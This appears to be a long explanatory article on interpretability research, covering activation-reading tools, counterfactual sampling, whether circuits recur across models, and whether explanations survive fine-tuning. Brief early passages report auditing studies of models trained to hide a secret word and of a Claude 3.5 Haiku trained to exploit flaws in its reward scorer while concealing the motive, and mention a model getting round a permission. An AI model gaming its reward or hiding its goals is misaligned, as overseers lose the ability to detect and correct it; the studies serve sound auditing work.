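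Even so, it matters for how companies use these tools. In a shorter account of the study, Karvonen and colleagues discuss Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes on new models. Researchers might conclude from activations that a model regarded getting round a permission as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have respected the permission had it regarded getting round it as illegitimate, and nobody has tested that situation. Karvonen and colleagues think causal claims based on the tools' outputs should count only as suggestive evidence.

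Karvonen and colleagues also question whether the tools are needed to come up with explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had published four cases in which the natural-language autoencoder pointed to a cause. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian because of training examples in which someone had translated the prompt but not the response. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older models. In every case, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. This suggests that the causes were not very surprising, but someone with three guesses would still have to decide which one to investigate. Karvonen and colleagues also knew the published causes when they wrote the descriptions.

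### When the cause is not in the conversation

Tools that read activations have done better when researchers trained a model to behave in a certain way and to hide the reason. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues used models that give hints about a secret word but never state it. An activation oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of examining a model's internals. On two of three tests of this kind, the oracles did at least as well as the best prompt-only method, which had the model complete a sentence such as "The secret is".

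In a harder test, an AI auditor had to find out why a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved strangely, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. Anthropic had trained it to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, auditors found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with this tool and less than 3% of the time without it. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let auditors search the text from the model's first phase of training, a plain search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, whether or not auditors had the data.

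The tools seem to be most useful when the relevant information is in the weights and the auditor can't find it anywhere else. On more ordinary tasks, simple methods are hard to beat. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues found that an activation oracle could detect when a model was making something up, but in an informal check, prompting a model also did well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score highly on the tests they used to track their autoencoders during training.

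The CHIVE study contains one more comparison, between knowing a model from the inside and knowing its record. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 measured outcomes of edits to its own prompts. On new claims it then did about as well as the much stronger Opus 4.8. Perhaps Qwen had learned to consult its own internal state. To find out, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same kind of data about Qwen, in equal amounts, and it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The reverse experiment, with Llama as the subject, gave the same result. Past behaviour was apparently enough, with no sign that either model had special access to itself. (An earlier study of the same two models did find such access on a narrower task, and Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ.)

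### What would the model have said?

CHIVE measures how often a behaviour occurs, but someone explaining a single output wants to know what the model, having given that output, would have said if the prompt had been different. If sampling is switched off, one can find out by running the other prompt. With random sampling, the question is at the counterfactual level of causal claims, and researchers disagree about what it means.

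Suppose that a model, when asked for the capital of Texas, gives "Austin" a probability of 60% and "Houston" 40%. When asked for the state's largest city, it gives "Austin" 30% and "Houston" 70%. Someone asks for the capital and gets "Austin". Would the model have answered "Houston" if they had asked for the largest city?

One approach keeps the random draw fixed and changes only the prompt. A simple sampler draws a number *u* between 0 and 1, then goes down a list of tokens, adding up their probabilities until the total exceeds *u*. The list might always be in the same order, with "Austin" first, or it might start with whichever token is more probable.

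| Random draw *u* | Capital, either sampler | Largest city, fixed order | Largest city, most probable first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | Austin | Austin | Houston |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | Austin | Houston | Houston |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | Houston | Houston | Houston |
| 0.7 to 1 | Houston | Houston | Austin |

Since the model said "Austin", *u* must have been below 0.6. With the fixed order, half of the draws below 0.6 give "Austin" again, so there is a 50% chance the answer would have been "Houston". With the other order, it would certainly have been "Houston". Yet both samplers produce "Austin" 30% of the time when asked for the largest city, and nobody could tell them apart with any number of ordinary runs.

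*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) and *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) define the counterfactual answer by choosing a particular sampler. It draws a separate random number from a Gumbel distribution for each candidate token, adds it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. To find the counterfactual answer, one keeps the random numbers and recalculates the totals with the new probabilities. If nobody saved the numbers, one can draw values that would have produced the observed text.

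In the Texas example, this sampler also gives "Austin" a 50% chance of remaining the answer when the question changes. If the edit had instead raised "Austin" from 60% to 70%, the answer would certainly have stayed the same. This property, called *counterfactual stability*, means that the answer never switches to a token whose probability has grown by a smaller factor than the original token's. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the method always makes the observed token more likely than in a fresh run. In this example, "Austin" has a 50% chance instead of 30%.

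Sander Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects that the method replaces the sampler while assuming that the model stays the same. Beckers argues that if the details of the sampler matter, one should use the real sampler, but that this leads to absurd results. For example, if a computer's random numbers depend on when the program runs, what the model would have said to a different prompt could depend on whether it ran on Tuesday or Wednesday, even though the day is irrelevant to the question.

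His alternative is to treat sampling as truly random. The original draw then gives no information about what would have happened with another prompt, and the counterfactual probabilities are the model's probabilities for that prompt. The chance that the model would still have output "Austin" is 30%. Anyone can estimate this by running the new prompt many times, even on commercial models whose samplers are secret.

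Suppose an edit, such as adding a space, leaves the probabilities at exactly 60% and 40%. On Beckers's account, there is a 40% chance that the model would have said "Houston" if the space had been there. That is hard to accept for someone who wants to say that the space made no difference to this answer. But if the draw really was random, there may be no fact about what a second draw would have produced.

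Beckers makes stability optional. To add it, one excludes the tokens that the stability rule forbids and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to one. For the extra space, this leaves only "Austin". For the change from capital to largest city, it excludes nothing, so "Austin" keeps its 30%. The Gumbel sampler's figure of 50% therefore depends on assumptions beyond stability, and Beckers sees no good reason for them. He also thinks stability is the wrong choice for explanation. The aim there is often to find a small edit that would have changed the answer, and a rule that favours the original answer makes such edits harder to find.

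CHIVE collects new responses after every edit, so its measurements fit Beckers's account. The choice of definition hardly matters for its clearest findings. Renaming the parameters of randomNum reduced the error from 26 responses in 30 to 1 in 30. If we take these as the true rates, a response with the error would have had at most a 1 in 26 chance of still having it under the new names, whichever sampler the model used. In the Texas example, by contrast, the chance of "Austin" remaining could be anything from 0% to 50%. The definition matters most for edits with moderate effects, many of which CHIVE leaves out because it excludes changes of between 15 and 50 points.

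## Whether a circuit found in one model exists in another

Karvonen and colleagues' Llama model learned to predict Qwen's behaviour from a record of that behaviour alone, which did not require the two models to share any components. A circuit traced in Qwen, however, is evidence about Llama only if Llama computes its answer in a similar way.

The *universality hypothesis* holds that models trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Chris Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that if it were true in the strongest sense, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of features and find its entries in one model after another. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to study the few models that matter most to society and "hope they stop changing every year". It might also be partly true, so that some lessons carried over to other models and others did not.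 Trott (2025) quotes this passage in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* and argues that the field still has no theory of which findings should carry over, or to which models.

### What "the same circuit" could mean

In GPT-2 small, one of the heads that copy the name "Mary" is head 9 in layer 9. The layer number describes when the head runs, but the head number is only a label. The heads in a layer work in parallel and the model adds up their outputs, so swapping two heads along with their weights doesn't change the model's output. If someone trained GPT-2 small again from different random starting weights, there would be no reason to expect head 9 to do the same job.

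Trott therefore proposes five ways in which components of two models might correspond, borrowing from the way neuroscientists classify cells:

- *Function*: both models have heads that do a certain job, wherever those heads are.
- *Timing*: the heads appear at a similar point in training, for example after two billion tokens.
- *Position*: they are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth, such as halfway through the model.
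- *Relation*: they interact with other components in the same way, for example by reading what a certain kind of head wrote one layer earlier.
- *Place in weight space*: their weights form a similar geometric arrangement.

Trott considers a shared function the minimum requirement, and probably the only strict one. Meeting the other criteria makes it more believable that two circuits are alike.

A match in function is weak evidence of a shared circuit if the function is too broad. Every model that answers "Mary" must have components that raise the logit of "Mary", so finding them in a second model adds no evidence. Finding heads that attend to the name that occurs only once and copy it is more informative, because a model could have done the task in another way. Heads are also a coarse unit for comparison. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*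 that a single head, like a single neuron, can respond to several unrelated things. Two heads might therefore match on one task and differ on another.

### Induction heads

Trott's most promising candidate for a mechanism that many models share is the induction head. It continues a sequence of the form A B … A with B. Take the text "The road to Quill Marsh was closed, so nobody went to Quill", and suppose that "Quill" (A) and "Marsh" (B) are one token each:

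1. At "Marsh", a previous token head attends to the token before it and records that this token was "Quill".
2. At the second "Quill", the induction head looks for a position with the record "Quill came before this". It finds "Marsh".
3. The induction head copies "Marsh" to the current position, which raises the logit of "Marsh" as the next token.

This works even though Quill Marsh does not exist, because the heads only need the earlier text. Researchers use the same idea to find induction heads by giving a model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens. They then measure how much attention each head pays to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token. A perfect induction head would score 1.

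According to Trott, earlier research supports four of the five correspondences. Induction heads occur in models of various sizes, appear at similar times, sit at similar relative depths, and by definition work with previous token heads. There is also good reason to expect induction heads, because documents often repeat names and phrases, and a model can predict text much better by detecting the repetition.

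Other studies have found mechanisms that resemble induction heads but are more abstract. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as "2 + 2 = 5". Certain heads infer the "add one" rule from the examples and apply it to the next sum. Repeating the experiment on Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B gave what the paper calls promising evidence that the mechanism is general. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which work on abstract patterns rather than particular tokens. These heads are separate from the ordinary induction heads, so two mechanisms can have similar descriptions without sharing any heads.

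### How much in-context learning they explain

Induction heads became famous as an explanation of *in-context learning*, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:", a model may answer "slow" without being told to give opposites. A head that only copies cannot produce this answer, because "slow" is not in the prompt.

The early evidence came from Catherine Olsson and colleagues, who in 2022 compared a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. The more the loss falls, the better the model uses what it has read. In small models with one to three layers and no MLP neurons, this ability improved when induction heads appeared, and ablating the heads impaired it.

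Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested a rival explanation, *function-vector heads*, in 12 open models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. These heads produce a vector that represents the task, such as "give the opposite". To find these heads, they average a head's output over many prompts for one task, then substitute that average for the head's output on prompts whose example answers are in the wrong order ("hot: short, tall: cold") and measure how much this restores the right answer.

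Yin and Steinhardt compared the top 2% of induction heads with the top 2% of function-vector heads. The two sets did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by only 5% to 15% in the other five. But heads that scored highly on one measure also tended to score fairly highly on the other, which had misled earlier researchers. Ablating induction heads reduced accuracy on tasks with examples, but in models with over a billion weights, it did little more harm than ablating random heads when Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads. Ablating function-vector heads still did serious damage when they spared the top induction heads.

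On the older measure, the loss on later tokens, induction heads instead mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights, though the difference shrank as the models grew. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how to define in-context learning.

The choice of task also matters. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with artificial token sequences. Ablating the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to guessing, and severely impaired one with 3 billion. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. A model can't use meaning to predict an artificial sequence, so this task probably relies more on induction than a task like naming opposites does.

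How a model is built also changes how much it relies on induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares an ordinary transformer with one that gained layers during training and one that runs some layers repeatedly. Ablating many induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one. In all three, ablating function-vector heads still did more harm than ablating induction heads on tasks with examples.

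A researcher studying a new language model can expect to find induction heads, but can't expect to know how much they matter. In Yin and Steinhardt's smallest model, induction heads and function-vector heads had similar effects on accuracy, but in larger models the function-vector heads dominated. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that this counts against strong versions of universality.

### Similar timing, different places

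Trott tested two of the correspondences on the simpler half of the mechanism, the heads that attend to the previous token. The test used models from Pythia, a family of open research models, with 14, 70, 160 or 410 million weights. The nine models of each size were trained from different random seeds, which set things like the starting weights.

For every head, Trott measured the average share of attention that goes to the preceding token:

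*R* = (1/(*n* − 1)) Σᵢ *A*(*i*, *i* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the sentence and *A*(*i*, *i* − 1) is the share of attention that token *i* gives to the token before it. The sum starts at the second token. In a sentence of four tokens with shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the head scores 0.6. Trott repeated this at 16 checkpoints, using sentences from ten stories.

In all 36 models, a high-scoring head appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion of the 300 billion tokens. The best head's score followed nearly the same path over time in models of the same size, with an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more sharply. The heads' location was much less predictable. Among the smallest models, they tended to form in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and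 the layer was not very consistent across sizes.

A correlation of 0.95 is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two curves that rise once, at about the same time, will correlate highly. The Pythia models also learned from the same text, which may be why their curves rise at similar times. Trott judged the heads only by where they attend and did not ablate them, so the experiment does not show that they do the same job.

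*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examines how Pythia models work out the meaning of ambiguous words, a task that requires more than looking one token back. The pattern was similar across seeds of the smallest model. This ability developed in much the same way, but the most important heads were in different layers.

### Matching heads one by one

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, asked whether each attention head has a counterpart in another training run of the same model. They used 26 model designs with 2 to 12 layers, training 50 copies of most designs and five of each 12-layer design. For each head in one copy, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of each of the other copies, then averaged the similarities.

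In an 8-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers were generally the hardest to match, especially in deeper models and on longer prompts. These scores measure average similarity, not the percentage of heads that reappear. Taking the best of eight candidates also raises the score, because one of them will often look fairly similar by chance.

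Bali and colleagues made heads more repeatable by training with AdamW, which keeps the weights from growing too large, instead of the older Adam. Heads in deeper models then matched better across copies, while the models predicted text about equally well. Whether a head exists in another copy therefore depends partly on a training setting that has almost no visible effect on performance.

They also report that the vectors that all the layers add to are more stable than the heads that help produce them. This would explain how two copies can behave alike with different heads. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because they used a measure that ignores rotations of the whole space to compare the vectors and a different measure to compare the heads, so the two sets of scores are not on the same scale.

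### The same steps with different heads

If heads change so much, it may be better to compare the steps they carry out. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights throughout training and found circuits for four simple tasks, including naming the right person.

In the model with 160 million weights, individual heads changed function while the model kept performing the tasks. Head 6 in layer 4 began to copy names after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Head 9 in layer 5 raised the logit of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this role late in training, as head 0 in layer 11 took on more of it.

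To check whether the method had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured three steps of the circuit for naming the right person: from the heads that detect the repeated name to the S-inhibition heads, from those to the name movers, and from the name movers to the output. The last step also includes *copy suppression heads*, which lower the logits of words that have already appeared.

For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating everything that could have contributed. For example, if ablating all the heads that feed the name movers lowers the logit difference by 2, and ablating only the S-inhibition heads lowers it by 1.4, the S-inhibition heads account for 70% of that step.

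Once the circuit had formed, these percentages stayed fairly steady through the rest of training. In every model with at least 160 million weights, they were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. The same broad method therefore persisted when the heads changed and when the model was seventeen times larger.

The circuits differed in their details. The circuit in the model with 160 million weights had no duplicate token heads, which the larger models used. Copy suppression heads helped the Pythia models by making the wrong name less likely, whereas in GPT-2 small they had made the right name less likely. Larger models also tended to have circuits with more components.

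The test somewhat favoured the original explanation, because Tigges and colleagues looked for heads that fit the roles known from GPT-2 small and so were more likely to find those roles than a new one. With a score of 50%, other components could contribute as much as the expected heads. But the expected heads could have accounted for less than half of any step, so the result is still evidence that the method recurs.

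Models may learn what they need most often first, which would explain why abilities appear at similar times in large and small Pythia models. If so, we should expect less agreement between models trained on very different text.

### Predicting a large model's circuit from a small one

If circuits correspond, it should be possible to use one model's circuit to predict another's. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried this with models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. A circuit here is a ranking of attention heads and whole MLP layers by how much they matter to a task. The method works as follows:

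1. Score every component of the small model on a task. Llama 3 1B has 528 components, so this gives a list *s* of 528 numbers.
2. Multiply the list by a table of learned numbers *W* to get a predicted score for each of the 700 components of Llama 3 3B.
3. Convert each predicted score into a number *m* between 0 and 1.
4. Run the larger model on a corrupted prompt, giving each component the activation *m* × (normal value) + (1 − *m*) × (corrupted value).
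5. Adjust *W* until the output is close to the model's normal output, with a penalty for keeping too many components.

A component keeps most of its normal activation at *m* = 0.9 and little of it at *m* = 0.1. Training *W* requires running the larger model many times, but not a separate search for its circuits. In the hardest version of the test, the researchers trained *W* on five tasks and used it to predict the circuit for a sixth.

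They scored each ranking by its average faithfulness over circuits of different sizes. The score can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out harmful components can outperform the full model. The table gives the best results for multiple-choice questions. "Direct" means that they scored the larger model's own components in the usual way.

| Models | Random table | Transferred | Direct | Transferred ÷ direct | Same, after subtracting random |
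|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

Shao and colleagues report the ratios in the second column from the right. These ratios make the weaker results look better than they are, because a random table already scores about 0.25. The last column, calculated from the rounded scores, corrects for this. After the correction, the transfer to Llama 8B recovered about a third of the available improvement over a random table, and two of the three Qwen transfers recovered almost nothing.

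On Llama 3B, predictions for an unseen task averaged 0.44 over six tasks, compared with 0.38 for direct scoring. But direct scoring did no better than chance on addition (0.26) and subtraction (0.25), so it was easy to beat there. Shao and colleagues suggest that the usual methods give cleaner results on small models, which would make a small model's circuit useful for finding the circuit in a larger model.

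Randomly reordering the small model's scores usually brought the result close to chance, so *W* depended on information from the small model. That information may not have been specific to the task. Li and Subramani found that, at the level of heads and MLP layers, circuits for different tasks are very similar. *W* could therefore do well by learning which components of the larger model matter for almost every task. A stricter control would be to feed in the small model's scores from an unrelated task and see whether the prediction gets worse.

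### Two models that read code

All the models in that experiment received a circuit from a smaller related model. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compares two models from different companies, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. It covers 58 programming concepts in Python and 57 in Rust, such as loops and imports.

For each concept, Wilam collects the neurons that are active on all of a varied set of programs containing it. Wilam then discards those that are also active when the keyword appears elsewhere, such as "for" in a comment. If 1,000 neurons respond to real loops and 200 of them do not respond to the word alone, the concept's score is 0.2.

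The two models gave high scores to many of the same concepts. The rank correlation was 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, which accounts for 41% and 45% of the variation in the ranks. However, the concept-specific neurons were most prominent around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen, but in layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. For simple statements such as "import" and "break", Qwen had a burst of active neurons in layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek had hardly any before layer 10. A probe or intervention designed for layer 18 of Qwen would therefore be in the wrong place at layer 18 of DeepSeek.

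Wilam concludes that the two models are similar in what gets its own neurons, but differ in where those neurons are and how activity builds up. The similarity may come from the keywords themselves, because Wilam explains the scores largely by how ambiguous a keyword is, and "for" is equally ambiguous for both models. Similar scores therefore do not show that the two models process a loop by similar steps.

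The causal evidence is also limited. Wilam ablated neurons in only one of the four combinations of model and language, Qwen with Python. The result was clearly as expected for four concepts, marginal for two and not as expected for one. The study is a single-author preprint about two models, so it shows that models can have the same content in different locations, but not how often this happens.

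### The case for convergence

Perhaps models differ because they are imperfect in different ways, and will become more alike as they improve. Huh and colleagues proposed a similar idea in 2024, the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. It predicts that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in design or training data, or one learns from text and another from images. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that, on this hypothesis, texts and images are both partial views of one underlying reality.

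Huh and colleagues tested whether two models place the same items close together. Suppose the three nearest neighbours of "dog" are "wolf", "cat" and "fox" in one model, and "wolf", "cat" and "horse" in another. The models agree on two of the three. Averaging this overlap over many items measures how similarly the two models arrange them. Better models tended to agree more with each other.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives two reasons why such scores can rise without real convergence. First, the score expected by chance depends on how many numbers a model uses to represent each item. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so deeper models have more chances to match by luck. Researchers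 can correct for both effects by shuffling the items, measuring how much agreement remains, and adjusting the score accordingly.

After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared, but near neighbours still matched across models. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that models increasingly match in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart those items are. The retest presents its result as a refinement of the original hypothesis, since models that matched in the whole arrangement would also match in the neighbours.

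Trott thinks that if the hypothesis is right, larger and better models might also converge on similar mechanisms. Consistent with this, the timing of previous token heads agreed more closely between larger models. But two models can represent things similarly and compute with them differently. For example, both might arrange the numbers from 0 to 99 on the same circles, while one adds angles and the other looks up the last digit. Agreement about which items are nearest neighbours is even weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, because the models could still arrange the items differently.

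The evidence from circuits is also mixed. Tigges and colleagues found that larger models had more stable circuits during training, but Yin and Steinhardt found that models rely on different mechanisms as they get larger. That shift is hard to describe as convergence unless the largest models eventually settle on the same balance of mechanisms.

### How much to expect in a new model

Suppose we know how GPT-2 small answers "Mary" and want to study another transformer trained on ordinary text. We can reasonably look for heads that detect the repeated name and heads that copy the other one, because these roles recurred in several Pythia models. If the new model is a Pythia model, we can also guess roughly when in training these heads appeared. We should be much less confident about which layer they are in, and have no confidence about their head numbers. We would have to measure how strongly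 each head contributes and identify the exact set of neurons again. Yavuz needed four, eight and seven neurons to flip the same film answer in three small models.

This applies mainly to small open models and easy tasks. Trott compared heads in models with up to 410 million weights, and Bali and colleagues in models with up to about 124 million. Tigges and colleagues traced circuits in models with up to 2.8 billion, and the other comparisons here stopped at about 8 billion. Shao and colleagues mention a study of the much larger Chinchilla as an exception. Researchers also choose tasks that even small models can do, and these may have only a few good solutions. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks could allow a wider range of algorithms, in which case models may differ more.

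Researchers could stop relying on universality and use automated tools to trace every new model from scratch. Trott replies that they would still need a way to describe and explain similarities among the resulting circuits. Tracing every available model also wouldn't show what is true of language models in general, because companies and laboratories choose designs and training data for their own purposes, rather than to give researchers a representative sample.

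## Whether an explanation survives an update to the model

Anyone can still download the GPT-2 small that OpenAI released in 2019, so an explanation of how it answers "Mary" can't go out of date. The models behind commercial chatbots do change, sometimes under the same name, and a trace of last month's model may not describe this month's. Whether it does depends partly on what the company changed:

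- *Fine-tuning* starts from the old weights and trains them further on a fairly small amount of text, such as sample conversations. Every head and neuron stays where it was and begins with its old role, so we should expect most of them to keep it.
- *Further pretraining* also starts from the old weights but continues with a large amount of general text. Components then have much more time to change, and heads in one Pythia model gained and lost roles over tens of billions of tokens.
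- *Training a new model* starts from random weights, even if the company sells the result under the old name. The only reason to expect similar circuits is then that separately trained models tend to share some mechanisms.

A release can combine these changes, and users often can't tell which they are getting. *Diff Mining* (2026) notes that updated versions of leading models are often refinements of earlier releases. The company may instead change only the software around the model, such as the hidden instructions it puts before every prompt. An explanation of the weights survives this change, but the model no longer receives the prompt that researchers traced.

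### A fine-tuned model that kept its circuit

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that a circuit can survive fine-tuning. It uses a box task like the one Rai and colleagues later tested. Each prompt describes seven objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q …") and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". Choosing one of the seven objects at random would be right 14% of the time.

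Prakash and colleagues compared Meta's Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions of it. Vicuna-7B had further training on chatbot conversations, and Goat-7B and FLoat-7B had further training on arithmetic. Goat's developers used LoRA, which saves computation by training only a small set of added weights, whereas FLoat's training could change all the weights.

Using path patching, Prakash and colleagues traced Llama-7B's answers to 72 attention heads, which work in four steps:

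1. At the first "F", *structure reader* heads collect information about that part of the list.
2. At the second "F", *position detector* heads use this to work out where in the list the right object is.
3. *Position transmitter* heads carry the position to the end of the prompt.
4. *Value fetcher* heads use it to attend to "apple" and copy the word.

Prakash and colleagues checked the middle steps by patching. One prompt listed boxes containing a document, a pot and a cross, in that order, and asked about the first box. The researchers replaced the outputs of the position heads with those from a prompt that asked about the third box in a different list. If these heads carry a position, the model should now answer "cross", and it often did. The role of the structure readers is less certain, because the researchers inferred it only from where those heads attend.

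They then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models, replacing the output of every other head with its average:

| Model | Further training | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with Llama-7B's 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

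Random sets with the same number of heads scored about zero. In Goat and FLoat, the heads of the original circuit alone did better than the whole of Llama-7B, so fine-tuning had made that circuit more effective.

Fine-tuning had also made the circuit bigger. When Prakash and colleagues searched Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads, which included nearly all of the original 72. The added heads had the same four roles. An explanation in terms of roles therefore survived the update, but a list of the original heads would have left out more than half of the new circuit.

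In their last experiment, they ran a fine-tuned model and Llama-7B on the same prompt and copied the outputs of the fine-tuned model's value fetcher heads into Llama-7B. Llama-7B's accuracy rose to the fine-tuned model's level. This could work only if both models represented the information in nearly the same way, which we could not expect of two models trained separately.

Prakash and colleagues caution that they studied one task and three fine-tuned models. Llama-7B also did the task correctly two-thirds of the time before fine-tuning, so it already had a working circuit for fine-tuning to improve.

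### When the old model could not do the task

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose tasks that the original models performed badly on, such as finding the least common multiple of two numbers. They fine-tuned three open models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion weights and looked for a circuit at each of several checkpoints. They defined a circuit as the 5% of edges with the highest scores and the components (nodes) those edges connect.

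During fine-tuning, the circuit's nodes mostly stayed the same, but its edges changed two to three times as fast. For example, if 4% of the nodes changed between checkpoints, about 10% of the edges did. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that fine-tuning only adds components to an existing circuit.

The difference between nodes and edges comes partly from how they are counted. A node stays in the circuit as long as any one of its edges does, so almost any disturbance, including noise in the scores, will change more edges than nodes. The two studies are also compatible, because Prakash and colleagues compared sets of heads, not edges, and a fine-tuned model could use the old heads but connect them differently.

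Wang and colleagues also found faithful circuits before fine-tuning, when the models got most answers wrong. The circuit for addition and subtraction had a faithfulness of 78%. A faithful circuit reproduces what the model does, including its mistakes, so finding one in each version does not show that the two versions work the same way.

### One list of features for two models

Attention heads are coarse units, and researchers would like to know which features an update added or removed. Training a separate sparse autoencoder on each version does not show this, because feature 512 in one does not correspond to feature 512 in the other. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes the same problem for checkpoints of one model.

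Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a solution at Anthropic. A *crosscoder* learns a single set of features from the activations of two models reading the same text. Feature *j* has one activation *f*ⱼ but two output vectors, *b*ⱼ for the base model and *c*ⱼ for the chat model that developers made from it. Training minimises

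*L* = ‖*h*₁ − Σⱼ *f*ⱼ*b*ⱼ‖² + ‖*h*₂ − Σⱼ *f*ⱼ*c*ⱼ‖² + λ Σⱼ *f*ⱼ(‖*b*ⱼ‖ + ‖*c*ⱼ‖)

Here *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the two models' activations. The first two terms measure how badly the features reconstruct them, and the third is a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

If a feature is useful for only one model, its vector for the other should shrink to nothing. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two vectors:

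Δⱼ = ½(1 + (‖*c*ⱼ‖ − ‖*b*ⱼ‖) / max(‖*c*ⱼ‖, ‖*b*ⱼ‖))

A feature scores 0.5 if its base and chat vectors have equal length. If the base vector has length 0, the feature scores 1 and looks new in the chat model. If the chat vector has length 0, the feature scores 0 and looks lost.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups: shared, base only and chat only. Each model had between four and five thousand features of its own, so about 99% were shared. Nearly all the shared features pointed in similar directions in both models. For a few thousand, the directions were unrelated or opposed, and the researchers suspected that the chat model used these old concepts in new ways.

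The 99% figure is encouraging for anyone with an old explanation, but less so than it first appears, because one trace can rely on many features. Suppose that an update removes 0.5% of the base model's features at random and that a trace relies on 100 features. The chance that at least one of them is removed is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Real changes are probably concentrated in conversational features, so a trace about state capitals would be more likely to survive than under random removal, and a trace about refusing a request would be less likely to.

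Lindsey and colleagues describe the work as preliminary and say that most of the features belonging to one model were not readily interpretable.

### Features that only look new

Some of those features may not have been new. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed two ways the penalty can make a shared feature look new.

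First, it can shrink a weak vector to zero. Suppose a concept has strength *s* in a model whenever its feature has an activation of 1. Training sets the vector's length *d* to minimise (*s* − *d*)² + λ*d*, which gives *d* = *s* − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a strength of 2 in the chat model gives a length of 1.5, but a strength of 0.4 in the base model gives zero. The concept then appears to be new in the chat model, although the base model had a weaker version of it.

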